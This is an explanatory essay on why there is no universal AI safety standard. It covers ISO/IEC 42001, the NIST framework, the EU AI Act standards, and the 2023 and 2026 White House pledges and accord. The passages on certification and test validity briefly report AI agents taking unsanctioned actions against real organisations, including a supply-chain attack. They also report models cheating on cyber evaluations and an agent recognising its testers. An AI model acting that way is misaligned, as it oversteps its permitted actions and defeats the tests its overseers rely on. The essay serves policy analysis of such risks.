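# Why there is no universal AI safety standard, and why AI firms put safety and ethics second

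## What an AI safety standard is and what universal adoption would require

Generative-AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other material on request, and a small number of companies build the most capable ones. An AI safety standard is a shared, written specification of what a developer must do or show to keep such a system's risks acceptable. As of 6 December 2026, no such standard governs all of these companies, which work under a mix of formal standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, laws that differ between jurisdictions, and promises.

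Voluntary commitments make up a large part of current AI safety governance. These are public promises that no law obliges a company to make and no authority enforces. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes one such promise, the Joint Commitment released by the White House and leading AI companies in 2026, as a step towards self-regulation. Many companies also publish a safety framework, which is their own policy on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which more safeguards become necessary. Law has moved more slowly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to require risk management by law.

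Universal adoption would mean that every relevant developer follows the same requirements, that someone outside the company checks compliance, and that breaches have consequences. Electrical safety comes close to this.

### Kinds of standard

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces the international definition of a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Sharing a standard matters as much as writing one. When fire destroyed 1,526 buildings in Baltimore in 1904, crews came from as far away as New York, but many could not help because their hose couplings, which presumably worked at home, did not fit the city's hydrants. *The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009) contrasts this with a fire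 23 years later in Fall River, Massachusetts, where 20 neighbouring towns used the same couplings and helped to save the city.

A company that makes electric coffee pots may face three kinds of rules. A management-system standard covers how the company organises itself, including who is responsible for quality, what records staff keep and how they investigate complaints. A technical standard sets out how to test the pot and what result counts as a pass. A legal requirement is a duty that a public authority can enforce, such as a ban on selling pots that fail the test. Trade law separates legal requirements from the other two. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook 2022* (2022) explains that, in World Trade Organization terms, "standards" are voluntary and "technical regulations" are mandatory.

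The same division applies to AI. A management-system standard might require a developer to name an executive responsible for risk and to review that risk every year. A technical standard might specify how testers should try to make a model help with a cyberattack, and how many of those attempts may succeed. A law might forbid release until the developer has filed the results. A management-system certificate covers only the organisation and its procedures, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

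Technical standards can also leave out a serious hazard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee-pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still start a fire. An AI test that measured only offensive language would have the same defect if the serious danger were that the model could help with hacking.

Drafting a good technical standard for the most capable models would be hard even if everyone were willing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and address systems built for a single task. They also find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the newer risks. Even the word "risk" has two official meanings. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty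 on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a company could count a missed launch date as a risk, along with a danger to the public.

Older industries have had time to develop safety standards and regulations. Car makers have ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. British regulations from 1992 require operators of offshore installations to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites both and notes that frontier AI lacks relevant standards.

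### Who writes standards and who checks

Most international standards come from committees of experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee called SC 42. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the committee's membership list as one sign of each country's participation in AI standard-setting. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC begin work on standards when the European Commission asks them to. The United States leaves most of the work to private organisations. In 2009, Breitenberg counted more than 600 of these organisations, with about 50,000 voluntary standards between them.

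These committees reach consensus when no participant sustains an objection on a matter of substance, even if the participants are not unanimous. Breitenberg adds that no single interest should dominate, and warns that whoever pays for the work can end up controlling it. That warning applies particularly to AI, where the developers hold much of the knowledge and most of the money. Industry has a still larger role in a self-regulatory organisation, where it runs the body that sets and enforces its members' rules, sometimes under a government agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring such a body in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

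Checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment, and standards bodies often leave it to others. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, for example, explains that ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. An assessment begins with gathering evidence by testing a sample, inspecting a factory or auditing records. Someone then decides whether the evidence is good enough and issues a statement. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if it comes from the maker and a certification if it comes from an independent body. Repeat checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid as the product changes. Another body may accredit the certifiers by examining their competence and independence.

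Carnahan and Phelps say a supplier's own declaration is generally used when a failure would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist, or when someone can take a faulty product off the market. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly because the possible harm is large and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. This is the main argument for having an external auditor examine a developer's safety claims and practices.

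### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

Legislators can make a voluntary standard mandatory by referring to it in law. The US National Electrical Code is not itself a law, but state and local laws commonly mandate it, as ESFI's *The National Electrical Code (NEC)* explains. The European Union takes a less coercive approach, in which a company that follows a type of European standard called a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with an EU law. The company can still prove compliance in another way, but *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence, which gives most companies a strong reason to use the standard.

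Customers can have nearly the same effect. Breitenberg describes health care standards that become "quasi-mandatory" because buyers worried about patients and lawsuits insist on them, and manufacturers that ignore them struggle to compete. Government agencies can also do this by writing a standard into their contracts.

Fire insurers supported the laboratory behind the best-known American safety mark, the UL mark now found on appliances around the world. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the work of William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with $350 of equipment and modest support from two fire-insurance associations, whose members stood to gain from fewer fires. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI standards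 will work in a similar way, by turning technical dangers into financial risks that insurers, investors and buyers can price.

Courts can also push companies to follow a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because judges in negligence cases ask what a reasonable company would have done and may consult a published framework to decide. This pressure comes late, since someone must first suffer harm and bring a claim.

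### Four questions to put to any rule

Whatever form a rule takes, four questions show how near it comes to universal adoption:

1. Who is covered?
2. What exactly is required?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?

Electrical equipment in American workplaces is subject to a system that sets safety requirements, tests products against them and enforces their use. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use approved equipment in 39 product categories. Standards organisations write the technical requirements, and private laboratories recognised by OSHA do the testing. These laboratories must be wholly independent of manufacturers and users. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) explains that a laboratory tests a sample, inspects the factory, authorises the maker to apply the laboratory's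 mark, and returns periodically to confirm that the product has not changed. OSHA audits the laboratories and can penalise employers whose equipment lacks approval. It has no authority over manufacturers, but they have good reason to seek certification because many of their customers are employers who must comply, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

An AI safety rule can have very little effect even if every developer adopts it. Suppose every frontier developer in the world signed a promise to "test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before release". One company could spend an afternoon asking its model twenty questions, another could pay professional hackers to work on theirs for two months, and both would have kept the promise. Either could then release its model regardless of the results, because the promise doesn't make release depend on them. No outsider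 would see the tests, and a company that skipped them would face some bad publicity at most.

A universal AI safety standard would not have to be perfectly uniform. FEMA's *National Electric Code (NEC)* states that all 50 US states have adopted the electrical code, but IAEI Magazine's *U.S. Electrical Codes & Regulations (2017 Update)* (2017) shows that some states leave the decision to local governments. Equipment that carries only the European CE mark does not meet OSHA's requirements. Electrical safety still works, through overlapping systems that each have a precise test, someone to check compliance and a penalty. An AI standard that achieved as much would be universal for practical purposes.

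### The companies a universal standard would have to cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most are American, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Microsoft and Meta also train large models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with all six companies except Meta to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

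China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, in Paris. Several of these companies publish model weights for anyone to download, so people can run their models in countries where the developer has no office and no regulator has examined them.

Legal definitions of the group set different thresholds. CSIS found that US bills tend to set high ones, based on the computing power used in training and on a company's spending or revenue. The EU's threshold is lower, and its authorities can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. A developer may therefore be covered by one regime but not another for the same model.

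### Ethics and safety

Public debate often treats ethics and safety as one subject, though different teams often work on them. Ethics here covers fairness, privacy, consent and harm to users. A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men raises an ethical problem even if it works exactly as designed. Safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers is a safety problem even if it treats its users fairly.

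Many cases involve both safety and ethics. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person has malfunctioned and harms a user. Someone who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person misuses the system and violates that person's consent. The categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence, don't separate safety from ethics either. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* lists them as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

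The distinction between safety and ethics matters legally. The US state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of rights. A developer could manage every catastrophic risk defined in those US bills without checking whether its model discriminates. Good conduct on safety is therefore weak evidence of good conduct on ethics, and vice versa.

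### How to test the charge of "afterthought"

Critics say that AI companies treat safety and ethics as an afterthought. Here, that means a company decides on its products and launch dates first, then gives safety and ethics whatever time, money and influence remain. Four kinds of evidence can help test this claim.

| Evidence | Supports the charge | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safeguards arrive after release or after public harm | Testing ends early enough to change the product or the launch date |
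| Money | Safety teams lose staff or never receive the computing power they were promised | The company pays for safety work that no law or customer demands |
| Authority | Safety staff can advise but cannot delay a launch | Someone responsible for safety can stop a launch, and has done so |
| Conflicts | The launch goes ahead despite unresolved warnings | The company gives up revenue or a lead over rivals to fix a problem |

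Cases where a company's aims conflict deserve the most weight, because only they show which aim it puts first. A large safety budget is weaker evidence if the company has never lost a sale over safety. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. This suggests that the company put safety ahead of revenue, since a wider release would presumably have earned more.

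The public record can make AI companies look either less or more careful than they are. Employees who lose an argument over safety sometimes resign and speak to reporters, while a launch delayed three weeks for more testing may leave no trace outside the company. But companies also advertise their restraint. Their preferences about regulation are hard to interpret too. CSIS notes that a company that supports light rules may not want to do less on safety, since it may want to choose its own methods. Whether that reading is fair depends on whether the company then does the safety work.

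Poor safeguards can also have causes other than indifference. Scientists may not yet know how to build better ones. Failures may impose costs on other people that don't appear in the firm's own accounts, which economists call externalities. Competition can start a race to the bottom, in which each firm puts less effort into safety because its rivals may do the same. A company in such a race could launch too early even if its managers sincerely cared about safety, and replacing them would change little.

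## Formal standards: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's harmonised standards

Three sets of official documents come closest to an AI safety standard, but a developer could follow all three fully and still not know whether its newest model was safe to release. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that build or use AI. In the United States, NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. European committees are writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

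### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard with the same structure as ISO 9001, the widely used quality standard. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits its own work and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company chooses the controls that suit its risks and must justify any it leaves out.

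A certificate means an independent auditor examined this management system and found it met the requirements. It usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and covers only the part of the business named on it. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025. Microsoft holds certificates for particular products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services hold them for AI services they sell to other businesses.

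Suppose a certified developer decides its model should give useful help with malware in no more than 1% of attempts, but its testers get such help in 8%. Staff must record the result and report it to the responsible executive, who can accept the risk, write down the reasons and approve the launch. An auditor will later see that everyone followed the procedure. The developer also chose the 1% limit itself, and the same result would have passed under a limit of 10%.

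The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on). Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the year before. The auditors had assessed the company's procedures, not the behaviour of a model that did not yet exist, so the incident doesn't show that they made a mistake.

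A certificate still has some value. A company with a named executive, an incident log and regular audits is more likely to notice a problem and will find it harder to deny knowing about it.

### The NIST framework and the US standards centre

Congress directed NIST to write its framework, as NIST's *Advancing AI* notes, and the agency released the first version in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company that makes a coding assistant might use them as follows:

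- **Govern:** The company decides who is responsible for risk, who may approve a release and how staff can raise objections. These rules apply to the other three functions as well.
- **Map:** Staff describe what the assistant is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. They note that criminals could ask it to write malware.
- **Measure:** Testers try to obtain malware and count how often they succeed.
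- **Manage:** Managers rank the risks and choose a response, such as blocking certain requests, delaying the release or accepting the risk.

In *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*, Chen (2026) describes the four functions as a structured way to catch risks before frontier models reach production. They can help a company find a risk, but the framework explicitly does not prescribe risk tolerance, so the company decides how much risk is too much. Companies use the framework voluntarily, and NIST neither issues certificates nor penalises companies that ignore it. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which suggests voluntary actions for each of 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The framework remains in place under the Trump administration, and NIST still lists it on its retitled AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

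The part of NIST that deals most directly with frontier models has had three names since late 2023. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a department statement, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

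The centre's mandate has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats much of the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research. It develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards and makes voluntary testing agreements with companies. NIST says these agreements cover testing both before and after a model's release. The centre has no power to make a company take part or to stop a launch.

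The centre also has few resources. ABC News reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was fired in April 2026 within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the centre had grown closer to the White House and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could bias the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report of plans to move three senior officials there.

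Some publication has since resumed. On 24 November 2026 NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft with comments open until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack. The centre is therefore still working out how to measure a danger that a safety standard would have to limit.

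### How the EU's harmonised standards fell behind

European standards will have more legal force. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that controls the safety of products such as lifts. Many of the requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and engineers will look to the harmonised standards for what that means.

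The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work. It could adopt international standards that suited the Act, but ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor match because it starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee therefore began writing a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286.

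The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for finishing the set. By then they expected the work to run into 2026, although the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. After the experts agree on a draft, national standards bodies must comment and vote on it in a public enquiry, the committee must answer the comments, and the members usually vote again. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the process. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that won its first vote could go straight to publication. They aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. prEN 18286 was the first of the set to enter its public enquiry, also in October 2025.

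In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties as well. They would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The flaw in this plan was that many of the experts who write standards work for companies that will have to obey them, and those companies would have gained time from each late draft, up to the final dates. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, accepted the postponement but made the two final dates fixed start dates.

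In early December 2026 the full set of harmonised standards is still unfinished, and the first of the postponed duties is about a year away. Even after publication, a standard gives a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has assessed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

Even when finished, the EU's harmonised standards would not cover most of what makes frontier models dangerous, because the Commission requested them for high-risk systems. A code of practice spells out the separate duties for general-purpose models. If a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a frontier model, the harmonised standards will help show whether the tool is accurate and treats applicants fairly, but they will not require anyone to check whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon.

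### What the Oxford researchers found

Companies' own safety frameworks do address dangers of that kind. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including the general standard ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and a standard for medical devices. It found that the frameworks and the standards had nearly opposite strengths.

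| Subject | Company safety frameworks | International risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Name specific dangers and set thresholds | Offer a general method with no thresholds for frontier AI |
| Meaning of "risk" | Often unstated | Defined |
| Responsibility | Differs by company: an officer, a group or senior executives | Top management, with a separate body to oversee it |
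| Staff and money | Mostly vague or missing | The company must provide enough |
| Serious incidents | Some set up reporting | The general standards do not deal with it explicitly |
| Testing by outsiders | Some provide for it | Rarely mentioned |
| Updates | Companies can revise them at any time | About every 5 years for ISO, 3 to 12 for IEC |

The researchers recommend combining the two. A future standard would keep the companies' thresholds but require developers to justify them and tie each one to the severity and likelihood of harm. It would also list in advance the possible responses to a bad result, such as strengthening safeguards, halting development or withholding the model. Developers would then have less freedom to decide what a result means after seeing it.

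In February 2026 Ziosi and colleagues followed this with their list of open problems, which covers risk management from planning to mitigation. They sort the problems into three types: questions on which scientists disagree, new AI safety practices that conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it, and failures to carry out what experts already agree on. They propose no solutions, and they warn that a short list of problems in some area may only mean that few people have studied it.

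### Why a pass mark is hard to write

A technical standard for frontier models would need a test that measures the right thing, a threshold for acceptable results, and enough stability for both to stay useful between revisions, but all three are in doubt.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and many AI tests have weak validity. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds the answer to a hacking exercise in a stray file gets a high score without showing any skill at hacking. Scores can also be too low. AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the field appears to be moving. If an agent completed three of ten attacks under a low limit and seven under a high one, and a standard allowed no more than five, the agent would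 pass only under the low limit.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. A standard that relied on such tests would have to rule out the possibility that agents behave better when they know who is watching, though this result does not prove that they do.

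Even with better tests, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. In aviation, regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can estimate failure rates from tests of parts and decades of flying. No comparable figure exists for frontier AI. To calculate the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic, a developer would have to estimate how many people would try, how much the model would help them, how many would succeed without it and how many people would die, with little evidence for most of these estimates.

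Part of the difficulty is political, because someone has to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and testing cannot settle that. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the control of advanced AI. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

Models also change faster than committees can revise a standard. According to AISI, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. Even at one doubling every six months, tasks would become about a thousand times longer over a five-year review period, after ten doublings. The trend may not last that long, but a small part of that increase would be enough for every new model to pass a test, which would make the test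 useless.

### Best practice before standards

The British government is starting with something less formal. On 22 September 2026, the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out how it will develop best practice with companies and other governments. AISI hopes this could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is acting now because AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and because dangers are appearing earlier, while a model is still in development. It also says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

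This order of work suits a young field, because engineers can try a practice and drop it if it fails. AISI has also spent three years testing frontier models, some of them before release, which is experience most standards committees lack. An international network of ten members, including the US and British institutes, is doing similar work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July.

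The plan's weakness is that it depends on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model, and write that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. A company that finds a proposed practice too expensive can decline to adopt it, and may also be able to withhold the model that would show why the practice was needed. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access as a gap.

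### Slow institutions or immature science?

Europe offers some evidence for the view that slow institutions explain the missing standard. The Commission gave the standards bodies almost two years, and they needed much longer. Many of the systems concerned do fairly narrow jobs, such as ranking job applicants, that researchers have studied for years. The science behind a standard for them is far from complete, but it is more settled than the science of frontier risk, so some of the delay must come from committees, enquiries and votes. NIST hopes to reduce similar delays with its "Zero Drafts" pilot project, which prepares early texts for standards bodies to work from.

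For frontier models, immature science explains the lack of a standard better than slow procedure does. AISI and CAISI can publish guidance without waiting for an international committee to reach consensus, and between them they have tested many of the leading models. If slow procedure were the main obstacle, they should have produced a usable pass mark by now. Instead, CAISI has issued a first draft on how to measure uplift, and AISI is still finding that its tests can be cheated. CAISI's small budget and the loss of its directors have surely held it back, but AISI has had about eight times the money and has no pass mark either.

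Some experts would rather wait, because a premature standard can entrench poor practice. In 2024, evaluators commonly assessed models by asking them hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. By 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks. A standard based on the question sets would have measured a model's knowledge of hacking but not its ability to carry out an attack. Companies would have had a reason to train their models for the test, and if meeting the standard had created a legal presumption of compliance, a good score could have protected the developer of a dangerous model.

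This is a strong argument against fixing a particular test or score too early, but a much weaker one against other kinds of requirement. A standard could oblige developers to state how much computing power they allowed in each test, explain why they chose their thresholds, report serious incidents and give outside testers access before release. None of these depends on knowing exactly how dangerous a model is, and most would remain useful as the tests improved. Several are close to what Ziosi and colleagues recommended in 2025. Delay also has a downside, since companies keep releasing models in the meantime under thresholds they set themselves and can change whenever they like.

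## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Companies can sign a promise much faster than a standards committee can agree on a text, which may take years. The White House has twice obtained safety promises from AI companies, under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both times. Researchers have since examined how well companies could show that they had kept the 2023 promises, and the results give some idea of what to expect from the 2026 ones.

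### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The last column of the table shows how many yes-or-no indicators researchers later used to score each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
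|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | 4 |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights against outside attackers and disloyal staff | 3 |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report vulnerabilities | 2 |
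| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children, and empower trust and safety teams | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI | 3 |

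The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having promised anything about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

Much of the wording was loose. Companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, for instance, which a firm could truthfully claim to have done with a team of five or five hundred. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

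### How researchers scored 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, each based on the wording of the eight commitments. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A company received one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

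The researchers used evidence available by the end of 2024. They collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents, then used an AI search tool to find material they had missed. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, so companies controlled their own scores through what they chose to publish.

The average score was 53%, or about 16 indicators out of 30. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple came last with 13%.

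Each of the 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's score of 83.3% means that it satisfied 25 and missed five. OpenAI was not among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, so it earned at least one of the three points there, and at least three of its five missing points must come from other commitments. If one of the five was for a programme to detect employees who might steal weights, publishing a page describing such a programme would have raised OpenAI's score to 26 out of 30, or 86.7%, even if the programme had been running for years.

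A company can also score well overall despite a serious gap. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for only three, so a company could score 90% without showing that it protects its weights at all. Meta scored zero on weights and still reached at least 60% overall.

Weight security was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This gap is worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average may overstate the problem, though, because several of the companies mostly use or adapt models that others build, and a promise to guard weights fits them poorly. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify which kinds of company they apply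 to.

### What a low score means

The study measured disclosure, so a company with a low score may have acted without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent defences around its model weights might say little about them to avoid helping attackers, and it may not be allowed to reveal information it has shared with a government. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they argue that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security. That seems right, since a company can confirm that it screens staff who handle weights without revealing its screening methods.

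The scores can also overstate a company's safety efforts. Because the evidence came from the companies, a firm could earn a point by describing a safety team that had little influence over its products. OpenAI's first place shows that it documented the most, not that it was the safest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores and were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may have encouraged better practice, or these companies may have had more to report and more staff to write it up.

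The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their word, but much better evidence that the commitments were flawed. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised, and the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

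### The June 2026 order and the summer talks

Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but the next important step at the White House was an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Trump signed it on 1 June 2026, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In it, he asked developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. An earlier draft had provided for a much longer review. According to an unsigned blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the final order set a review period of up to 30 days and directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The post is weak support for either detail.

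By early July the administration was negotiating with companies over how the reviews would work. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the planned standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework.

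The administration did not publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, and they had reason to be. A developer cannot follow rules it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies that have seen them comply, so a private framework cannot serve as a shared standard.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

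The September accord was public, and its main author was Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies it covers. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch the next week. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped to shape the text.

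Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Press reports give the document two titles. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono. The first title is more likely to be official, because the reports that link to Trump's own post of the document use it, but the document may well carry both.

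Under either name, the accord asks each company to take four steps:

1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says companies should make sure their models do not hack other systems.
2. **An internal team:** Staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
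3. **An external auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

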